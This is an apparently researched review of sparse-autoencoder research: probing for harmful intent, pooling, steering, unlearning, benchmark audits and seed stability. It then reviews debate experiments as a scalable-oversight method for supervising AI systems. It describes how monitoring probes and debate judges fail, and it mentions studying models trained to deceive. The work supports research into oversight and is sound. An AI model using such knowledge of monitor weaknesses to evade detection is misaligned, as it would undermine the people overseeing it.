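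| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK variant, 32,768 features | Personal data | None; each token separately | Raw and attention probes; fine-tuned DeBERTa | Better than other probes; level with DeBERTa or behind it |

### Does pooling explain the disagreement?

Anthropic's features did best with max-pooling, but at DeepMind max-pooling was only slightly better than reading one fixed token. Smith and colleagues suggested that the results differed because the evidence was in different places in the prompts. They thought that in their task the model gathers information about harmful content in the last token of the user's message, so a classifier that reads this token misses very little. The evidence in Anthropic's prompts may have been spread throughout, which would give max-pooled features an advantage over a last-token probe.

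Max-pooling suits SAE features because most of them are zero most of the time. The highest value of a "virus" feature across the prompt therefore shows whether viruses came up anywhere in it. The highest value of one number in a raw activation has no such meaning, and Kantamneni's team and OpenAI's both found that max-pooling raw activations worked poorly.

No team appears to have tested DeepMind's explanation directly. A direct test would be to run both teams' prompts through the same model and SAE, measure where the evidence is, and check whether pooling helps only when the evidence is spread out. Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain Anthropic's dataset to check whether its prompts were unusual.

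OpenAI's test is the closest because it used several tasks with the same model and SAE. Max-pooling substantially improved SAE probes on other tasks but worsened them on sentiment. Tillman and Mossing suggested that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. When they read SAE features only at the last token, performance on sentiment improved, and a variant that used the feature strengths from before the weak ones were set to zero was competitive with a linear probe, as DeepMind's explanation predicts.

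But Tillman and Mossing relied on earlier research for where sentiment appears in a review and did not measure this in their own reviews. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes sentiment as spread over the whole review, which may be why averaging over all the tokens did not hurt probes for sentiment, although it did hurt probes for truthfulness. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that, in three other models, evidence of harmful content often appears before the last token and a probe at the last token can no longer detect it. That study did not use SAEs.

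A second explanation is that Anthropic's baseline was too weak. Kantamneni's team compared max-pooled SAE probes with last-token linear probes on 60 datasets, and the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% without pooling. The team then gave the baseline its own way of reading the whole prompt. This *attention probe* learns two lists of numbers, q and v, and computes

score = Σ wₜ (v · xₜ), with wₜ proportional to exp(q · xₜ)

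where xₜ is the activation of token t and the weights wₜ add up to one. The list q determines which tokens count, and v determines what the probe looks for in them. With attention probes among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's team had itself suggested that pooling of this kind might improve both features and raw activations.

The two explanations are compatible. Evidence spread across a prompt would make a last-token probe a poor baseline, and an attention probe could gather that evidence without an SAE. The advantage OpenAI found for SAE probes might also shrink against attention probes, which Tillman and Mossing did not include in their comparison. Goodfire's SAE probes outperformed attention probes on a task that required a prediction for every token, so neither DeepMind's explanation nor the lack of an attention probe baseline can account for that result.

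Anthropic's extra biology text could also have mattered, since it improved the feature-based classifiers on every dataset except the one written by people. But OpenAI found an advantage without task-specific training of its SAE, and DeepMind saw no significant change when it added the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. DeepMind's linear probe was also almost perfect, which left pooled features little room to do better.

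The disagreement was still open in October 2026, when Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They point out that pooling alone cannot explain why some teams report better classification with SAEs, because teams on both sides had tried it. They call for a study that varies the pooling and the choice of features while holding the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort constant. They recommend that someone who already knows what to detect start with a well-tuned linear probe.

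Google's practice has moved the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes attention probes on raw activations and traces them to Kantamneni's paper, which had used them as a baseline for SAEs. But according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. When there are no labels to train a probe, SAEs compete only with other unsupervised methods of detecting concepts, and *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found them competitive with those.

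### Steering and unlearning

A researcher can also use an SAE to change what a model does, by fixing a feature at a high strength and passing the edited activation on through the model. *AxBench* tested this with concepts taken from existing descriptions of Gemma Scope features. SAEs did worse than both prompting and a much simpler kind of steering vector, which is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. The same method was among the best at detecting concepts, and SAEs were again not competitive.

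Jørgensen and Hansen argued that these results underrated SAEs, because the automatic descriptions often failed to identify what a feature would do. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept those that seemed able to affect the model's output, and chose a steering strength for each one. With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting.

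Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from choosing the wrong features. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result indicates what an SAE can do when it has a good feature for a concept. A developer who needs to control a particular behaviour may find no such feature.

Direct methods have also done better in more recent work. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2026 benchmark in which researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Vectors made from raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for vectors made from SAE features. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. As of late 2026, SAE steering is better than it first appeared, but these studies give no reason to prefer it when a prompt or a vector from labelled examples will do.

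Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to do this by suppressing SAE features related to hazardous biology. Other methods worked better, and their experiment later became part of SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. Suppressing features all the time can interfere with harmless text, so one later method intervenes only when the input appears to concern the unwanted topic. Another uses SAE features to decide how to change the model's weights, which removes the need to monitor the model while it runs.

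These successors report better results, but Lamsiyah and colleagues think the evidence does not establish a general advantage. The studies differ in the knowledge removed, the side effects measured, and how hard the researchers tried to make the model relearn what it lost. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the features and how much from better decisions about when to intervene. In a narrower case, Karvonen and colleagues found that when labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives at preventing a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. DeepMind's team considered the task somewhat contrived and the concept simple enough for an SAE to capture easily.

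### Finding dataset faults and hypotheses

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected this and doubted that linear probes alone would have revealed the problem.

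Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar fault. In their machine-written training data, requests about academic formatting appeared mostly in harmless prompts, and their classifier had learned to treat such requests as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When they added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature-based classifier and the one using raw activations judged almost all of them harmless. The same inspection of raw activations missed this weakness, and the phrases they found that way were far less effective.

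Kantamneni's team found two more faults in datasets. In a dataset for telling AI-written from human text, the AI texts ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature often conflicted with the labels, in many cases because the labels were wrong. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels.

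The team then found both faults without an SAE. For the AI-written text, they ran an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and found that punctuation activated it most. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* still describes the SAE route as considerably easier in practice, since public websites already list the features with descriptions and examples. The team also doubted that the probe method would work if the accidental pattern were only the second or third most important one, because a probe combines everything it has learned into a single score.

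The automatic descriptions of features need checking. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as responding to the names of researchers and authors. A user who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

The same approach can generate hypotheses. For example, a researcher who knows how many readers found each product review helpful can look for features that are more active in the helpful reviews, then turn those features' descriptions into claims to test. DeepMind's team listed this among the more promising uses of SAEs, along with auditing models for hidden problems. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a tool that applies the method to a classifier's mistakes by ranking features by the predictions and errors that occur when they are active. Lamsiyah and colleagues also think the best case for SAEs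 is discovery, where one set of features can be used for many different questions.

The evidence for these uses is mostly individual examples, and anyone can judge a discovered fault by looking at the data, whatever method led to it. It is still unclear how much time SAEs save. Kantamneni and Engels suggested a benchmark in which researchers must do a lot of this kind of investigation in a short time, and thought that SAEs might outperform other methods on it.

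## Did the sparse autoencoder failures count against the idea or against something the teams shared?

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its own probing experiment had gone badly, and other teams had reported failures in classification, steering and unlearning. How much these failures count against SAEs depends on how independent they were. All four projects used dictionaries that DeepMind itself had released, and researchers have since found serious faults in how the field measures SAE quality.

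### DeepMind's argument

Smith and colleagues accepted that an SAE could be useful without finding a model's true concepts, if such concepts exist. But they reasoned that if a method will eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting deception, it should already do something simpler methods cannot. They therefore looked for a practical task on which SAEs might outperform other methods, and compared SAEs with well-built baselines.

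The team found it disheartening that a linear probe outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful intent, but that result alone did not change their course. They wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because it was not yet clear which tasks suit SAEs best. They changed their minds as negative results accumulated, since SAEs had also failed to beat simpler methods in Kantamneni's classification tests, in *AxBench*'s steering tests and in an unlearning experiment. Most of the successes involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing use for them.

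The four failures barely count against the claim that SAEs are handy, but they could count heavily against the claim that SAEs are transformative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transformative method would beat its baselines on 60% of reasonable tasks and a merely handy one on 10%. Four independent failures would then have a probability of 2.6% if the method were transformative and 66% if it were handy, a ratio of about 26 to 1 in favour of "handy". If there were also a 30% chance that a shared flaw made every attempt fail, the ratio would drop to about 2.4 to 1. The strength of the evidence against the transformative claim therefore depends mostly on what the four attempts had in common.

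### What does a failed probe test?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote on X that the probing work had tested the early hopes that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed. He argued that even if an SAE listed every concept in a model's activations, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true, but found the arguments for it rather weak.

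In Duhem's terms, Marks had identified an auxiliary assumption. DeepMind's prediction assumed both that the features were good and that restricting the number of features would help, and either assumption could have been wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues, who reported one of the other failures, similarly concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

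Nanda replied that more than this one experiment had changed his mind. Several practical applications had failed, and the few successes were niche or limited to discovery. SAEs had also shown many defects, such as missing features and features that fail to activate when they should. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to linear probes, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Members of his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

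Marks accepted much of this evidence but thought some of it counted against interpretability in general. If a simple method that ignores a model's internal workings does a job as well as an SAE, then the job did not require looking inside the model, and a better SAE would not change that. He counted linear probes among these methods when researchers use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they find.

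Despite their disagreement, Nanda and Marks both treated the SAEs' own defects as real evidence against them, and both thought researchers could choose better tasks. Nanda especially favoured tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model. In the same discussion, another commenter described SAEs as an ordinary method for finding patterns in unlabelled data, like a clustering algorithm, rather than a way to find the directions a model truly uses. Marks largely agreed, and conceded that anyone who had hoped SAEs would give an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model should probably change their view substantially.

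Marks still saw a use for SAEs that the probing experiments had not tested. In earlier work, he and his co-authors had used SAE features, without any examples labelled by gender, to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. This made Marks less confident in the method, but he did not think it weakened the argument that the method could work where no such shortcut exists.

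Marks also said that a probing experiment would be a fair test if people used their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe could use. Kantamneni's team had tried something similar on three datasets with altered test examples. They gave OpenAI's o1 model descriptions of the eight most useful features and had it rank the features by relevance. On two of the datasets, a probe that kept only the top-ranked feature had a higher AUC on the altered examples, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains recovered only a small part of what the probes had lost when the test data changed. The evidence against Marks's proposal is modest because o1 saw only the automatic descriptions, some of which are wrong.

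Another commenter objected that these tests start from a human category. A model may use its own concept that overlaps almost perfectly with harmful intent as people define it, and an SAE that found the model's version would still score lower than a probe trained on the human one. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features help predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request. None of the four projects tested this.

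### The same dictionaries and some of the same people

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, which had limited research outside large companies. To help, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. All four projects behind DeepMind's decision used it. The fourth is the unlearning experiment in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024).

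| Project | Task | Models | Dictionaries | Authors who also signed DeepMind's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful intent | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, and SAEs retrained on chat data | All |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 classification tasks | Gemma 2 9B; Llama 3.1 8B for the core results | Gemma Scope; Llama Scope | Two of five |
| *AxBench* | Steering and detecting concepts | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope | None |
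| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning hazardous biology | Gemma 2 2B; the first Gemma 2B | Gemma Scope; the team's own SAEs | One of three |

Several of these researchers had helped build Gemma Scope and had reason to want it to succeed, which makes bias against it less of a worry. But the same people advised on several of the experiments and may have made the same choices in each.

The dictionaries also share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that DeepMind's team told them it had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same one. If the features an SAE finds depend on its seed, the four projects' results partly reflect that one seed.

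Even so, a fault specific to Gemma Scope probably doesn't explain the classification failures. Kantamneni's team got similar core results with Llama Scope, which other researchers trained for another company's model. The SAEs that Smith's team trained from scratch also performed worse than the linear probe.

The case is weaker for steering, because *AxBench* took both its dictionaries and its test concepts from Gemma Scope. It sampled 500 concepts per test from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope's features. This should have favoured SAEs, since every concept came with a feature that supposedly matched it. But where a description was wrong, the SAE had to steer with the wrong feature. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from SAEs by choosing and labelling the features differently, so the shared descriptions seem to have caused part of the failure.

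Farrell's team tested its method on both Gemma Scope and SAEs it had trained itself, and one check had different results on the two. The method pushes a biology feature to a negative value whenever it is active. To find out whether the feature's direction mattered, the team pushed along a random feature's direction instead. With Gemma Scope this made unlearning much worse, which suggests that the directions carried real information about biology. With the team's own SAEs on the older model it made no difference, so those SAEs may have served mainly to detect the topic, after which almost any disturbance would spoil the answer. Someone who had used only one set of SAEs could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how SAE unlearning works.

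The favourable results came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire, which all trained SAEs themselves, on their own data and mostly on other models. A weakness in public dictionaries could explain this pattern, but the teams' tasks and baselines also differed, and companies may be more willing to publish a success with their own tool. The obvious test is to run OpenAI's or Goodfire's task with a public dictionary, and Kantamneni's 113 tasks with an OpenAI or Goodfire dictionary.

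### Can the standard benchmark recognise a better SAE?

Researchers usually compare new SAE designs on SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who is also one of SAEBench's authors, audited six of SAEBench's evaluations. He asked whether repeating a test on the same SAE gives the same score, whether the score rises as an SAE trains, and whether it agrees with the truth on artificial data whose real features are known.

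Two of the evaluations failed several of these checks:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men. It switches off the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features that matter most to one classifier, such as one that recognises nurses, and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

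When these tests switched off 500 features, scores fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of the artificial data. At the standard setting, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained. TPP scores at that setting barely correlated with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones.

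Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. On nine of the 34 scores he examined, the best version was different for each seed, so a researcher who trained each version once would have learned almost nothing from those scores about which was best. Choosing at random would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time. Only seven scores separated the four versions better than chance, and four of those measured how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

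The audit does not invalidate the four failures, because none of them relied on SCR or TPP. The most reliable evaluation in the audit was a version of Kantamneni's test with the same 113 datasets. Repeating it on one SAE changed the score by about 0.2%, so the gap between SAE probes and linear probes is unlikely to be measurement noise.

The audit does weaken a different negative result. Kantamneni's team compared eight SAE designs and found no significant improvement from 2023 to late 2024. That would be discouraging if their measure could detect an improvement. But on Chanin's artificial data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% at recognising single features it should have learned, while its match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A newer design could therefore have been considerably better without scoring visibly higher. Real tasks are harder than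 these artificial ones, so the problem may be less severe in practice.

### Scores that nearly random dictionaries can match

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE has to learn anything to score well. They gave each dictionary entry a random direction and then limited how far training could move it. In their main baseline, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular).

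| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: does a feature's description predict when it is active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: can a single feature identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: can features change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In a causal edit, a researcher might copy features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

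The baseline behind these numbers was less random than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, which leaves room to learn a lot. Training the directions clearly helps, because when the team fixed them completely, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the causal editing score fell to around 0.6.

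Sparse probing was the exception. At one setting, a dictionary with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov's team suggests that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match any given concept by chance. The team describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well on interpretability as features from the trained ones, even though the random models had learned nothing about language. This is probably because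 text has structure of its own. A rare word produces a distinctive activation even in a random network, and a feature that responds only to that word is easy to describe.

A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they remained tied to one or a few words. The scores also separated random from trained models better when the models were small. Anthropic's 2023 study included a random model as a control and found a clear difference, but its model had only one layer. The control was sound for that experiment and misled only researchers who assumed the scores would work equally well on larger models.

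### Does repeated training find the same features?

If an SAE finds the concepts a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with the closest feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the pair had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

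In an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. In a smaller SAE trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so any single training run misses some interpretable features that another would find. Overlap fell as SAEs grew larger and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of its features.

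Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found more agreement. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others, though most features reappeared either in nearly all of the others or in almost none. The figure is higher partly because the study used a smaller dictionary, a different model and a looser test of similarity that ignored the encoder.

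The unstable features also mattered less, since removing some of the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Although individual unstable features seldom recurred, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, one map might locate a place by its distance north and east, and another might locate the same place by its distance north-east and north-west.

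This instability could explain part of the trouble with probes. A probe limited to one or two features depends on which coordinates the SAE learned, and a different seed might have produced better ones. But the coordinates make no difference to a probe trained on fully reconstructed activations, and DeepMind's probe of that kind also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, so instability alone cannot explain the failure.

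The amount of training data also affects the features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one common design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the larger run rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, but reconstruction and several SAEBench scores were already close to those of the larger run. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the runs differed in the amount of data as well as the seed.

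Two SAEs can therefore perform similarly even when most of their features differ. Ghosh's team infers that SAEs need much less data for many purposes than researchers usually give them. But a score that hardly changes can also mean that the test is insensitive. TPP was one of those scores, and after Chanin's audit, insensitivity is the more likely explanation for it.

Reproducibility doesn't prove that an SAE has found the true features either. Paulo and Belrose found the older ReLU design more stable across seeds than TopK. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while three other recent designs recovered 7 to 9%. Those three still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data because they had learned the most common features, but they missed nearly all the rare ones. An SAE that always found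 the same common features would look reliable but could still miss a rare concept such as deception.

### Hidden improvements and inflated successes

These faults affect the positive evidence more than the negative. Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs came from high interpretability scores and good reconstruction, and an SAE can achieve both while finding few of the model's real features. The four failures came from comparing SAEs with rival methods on the same tasks. A linear probe's performance at detecting harmful intent, for example, does not depend on whether random dictionaries score well on interpretability.

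Faulty measures may still have contributed to the failures indirectly. Designers improve SAEs through many small changes, keeping those that raise the scores. If a score is mostly noise, they will keep some useless changes and discard some good ones. The SAEs that failed in 2025 may therefore have been worse than the best the method can produce. This flaw would affect every dictionary designed with the same measures, so changing the model, the task or the team would not remove it.

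Even allowing for poor measures, there is strong evidence against the idea that current SAEs recover a model's own concepts more or less completely. SAEs trained from different seeds differ, they miss features in artificial data, and their reconstructions lose information. A fault in Gemma Scope could not have caused all three problems. The failures are much weaker evidence against the idea that some sparse dictionary could recover those concepts, because researchers have had no dependable way to tell whether they were getting closer.

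### Stopping work is not the same as rejecting the idea

DeepMind's team wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and it did not claim that the idea was false. It said it might return to sparse autoencoders if someone made progress on their main defects. It chose to spend its time on other things, including comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had trained to deceive.

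A team needs less evidence to move away from SAEs than to refute them. If it thinks SAEs have a 20% chance of transforming interpretability, and another approach that takes the same effort and would be equally valuable has a 30% chance, it should switch, but it would be wrong to report that SAEs don't work. The decision also depends on what everyone else is doing. DeepMind's team thought the field had over-invested in SAEs, which is a reason for some researchers, but not all, to move to other work.

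Google went on making SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools that the company released in 2025 for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This is consistent with the announcement, which said SAEs would remain part of the team's toolkit. Outside researchers can now repeat the failed experiments on new dictionaries, although if they all use Gemma Scope 2, they will again have a dictionary in common.

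## Can later implementations overturn an early failure, as happened with debate?

Two experiments in 2022 found that debate did not help people answer questions, but in 2023 and 2024 three teams reported that it could, partly using questions from the same collection. It is too early to know whether a better sparse autoencoder will likewise reverse the failures of 2025.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so if lying is harder than refuting a lie, honesty should be the best way to win. Most experiments have tested the weaker claim that a judge decides better with a debate than without one.

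### Two failures in 2022

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. With each argument, the writer selected up to three short snippets of the story as evidence. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds with the whole story to choose between the two answers. Depending on the condition, they saw only the story, the story with both sides' snippets, or the story with both sides' snippets and arguments.

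Judges were more accurate when they saw the snippets, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets added, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had not seen their opponents' arguments, so the team suggested that debate might need several turns. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 people in a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, and 72.2% when they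 also had the arguments and counter-arguments. When the team paid them to abstain unless they were fairly sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. The arguments had no significant effect under either payment scheme.

Badly written arguments probably don't explain the result. Members of the team rated a sample of the arguments at over 7 out of 10 on average, and most counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. But the second experiment was far from independent of the first, because it came from the same group, reused the first experiment's arguments, and again let the judges look through the story.

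### Three later implementations

Two researchers from the two-turn study then worked on a different version. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge never saw the story, only the debaters' arguments and short passages that the software marked as exact quotations. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

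The team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate again showed no advantage, this time with AI debaters.

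Debate succeeded a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument and had a model choose the most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question. Debate also helped language model judges, though they were less accurate than humans, at 76%, 54% and 48% respectively.

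Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks and four language models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, had no hidden article. Debate generally beat consultancy. It also beat having the judge answer directly when there was a hidden article, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Results were mixed on the tasks without a hidden article. On the five of these that used only text, GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with debate than when answering directly (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did worse with debate.

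Kenton's team acknowledged that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because half of the advisers have to defend a wrong answer. A judge who read the article directly did better than one who followed a debate about it.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1 | 2 | Judge decides | 3 | 3 |
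| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly college debaters; GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Gemini Pro 1.5, best of 4 |
| Judge's access to the text | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only | Quotations only on three tasks; nothing hidden on six |
| Quotation checks | Snippets link to the story | Snippets link to the story | Software marks exact quotations | Software marks exact quotations | Software marks exact quotations on three tasks |
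| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected people | Drawn from the same 19 people | 21 selected people; language models | Four language models |
| Baseline | Story and snippets | Story and snippets | Consultancy | Consultancy; question alone | Consultancy; question alone |
| Debate against baseline | 71.7% to 73.3% | 72.2% to 74.8% | 84% to 74% | 88% to 78% and 60% (human judges) | Better than consultancy; mixed against question alone |

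### Which change made the difference?

Michael and colleagues offered three reasons why they succeeded where the 2022 experiments failed: their debates had no fixed length, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not see the story. They changed all three at once, so their results could not show which of them mattered. Later experiments have tested the first two, and neither seems to matter much.

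Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one and two turns. These tests used model judges, so extra rounds might still help people, though the two-turn experiment of 2022 showed no sign of this. Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions.

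Letting judges check quotations can't explain the reversal, because the 2022 judges could click on a snippet and see it highlighted in the story. The checks matter when the text is hidden from the judge, since a debater could otherwise invent a plot that supports the wrong answer. When Khan's team removed the quotations and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate.

The evidence on debater skill is less clear. Khan's human judges did significantly worse when weaker models debated, although they were judging a different batch of questions. But a lack of selection for persuasiveness doesn't explain why Michael's GPT-4 debaters failed. Khan's first trial with human judges used the same long-context version of GPT-4 without that selection, and the judges were still right at least 86% of the time and did better than with consultancy. The two teams used different prompts and judges.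 Michael's team thought its prompt might have been at fault, and its GPT-4 debaters often repeated quotations they had already used.

The change of baseline has received less attention than these other changes, but it may matter as much as any of them. In 2022, even the judges who saw no arguments had snippets chosen by both sides. In the later experiments, judges in the comparison groups had one adviser's quotations or none at all. Khan's team also found that a model judge was much more accurate with the debaters' quotations alone than with the quotations and arguments together. Against the 2022 baseline, Khan's debates would therefore have failed too, at least with a model as judge. People may be similar, since 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations. Much of debate's benefit in the later experiments may come from showing the judge evidence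 chosen by both sides, which all the judges in the 2022 comparison already had.

The remaining explanation is that the judges could no longer see the story. This fits the results well, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing only whether judges could see the story. Kenton's tasks with and without hidden articles mostly differed in subject and difficulty as well. The pilot for the two-turn experiment came close to such a test, because its judges made their first decisions without the story, some with arguments and some with only snippets. The team used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit. Comparing the judges who had arguments with those who had only snippets would show whether the 2022 arguments helped people who couldn't consult the story.

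### Does debate work only when the judge lacks a text?

If hiding the text explains the successes, they may be weak evidence about debate's intended use. A person supervising a very capable AI might have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Khan's team had tried debate without hidden information and found that it did not help. On nine of ten sets of questions, GPT-4 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. Claude 2 did not improve when judging GPT-4 debaters either.

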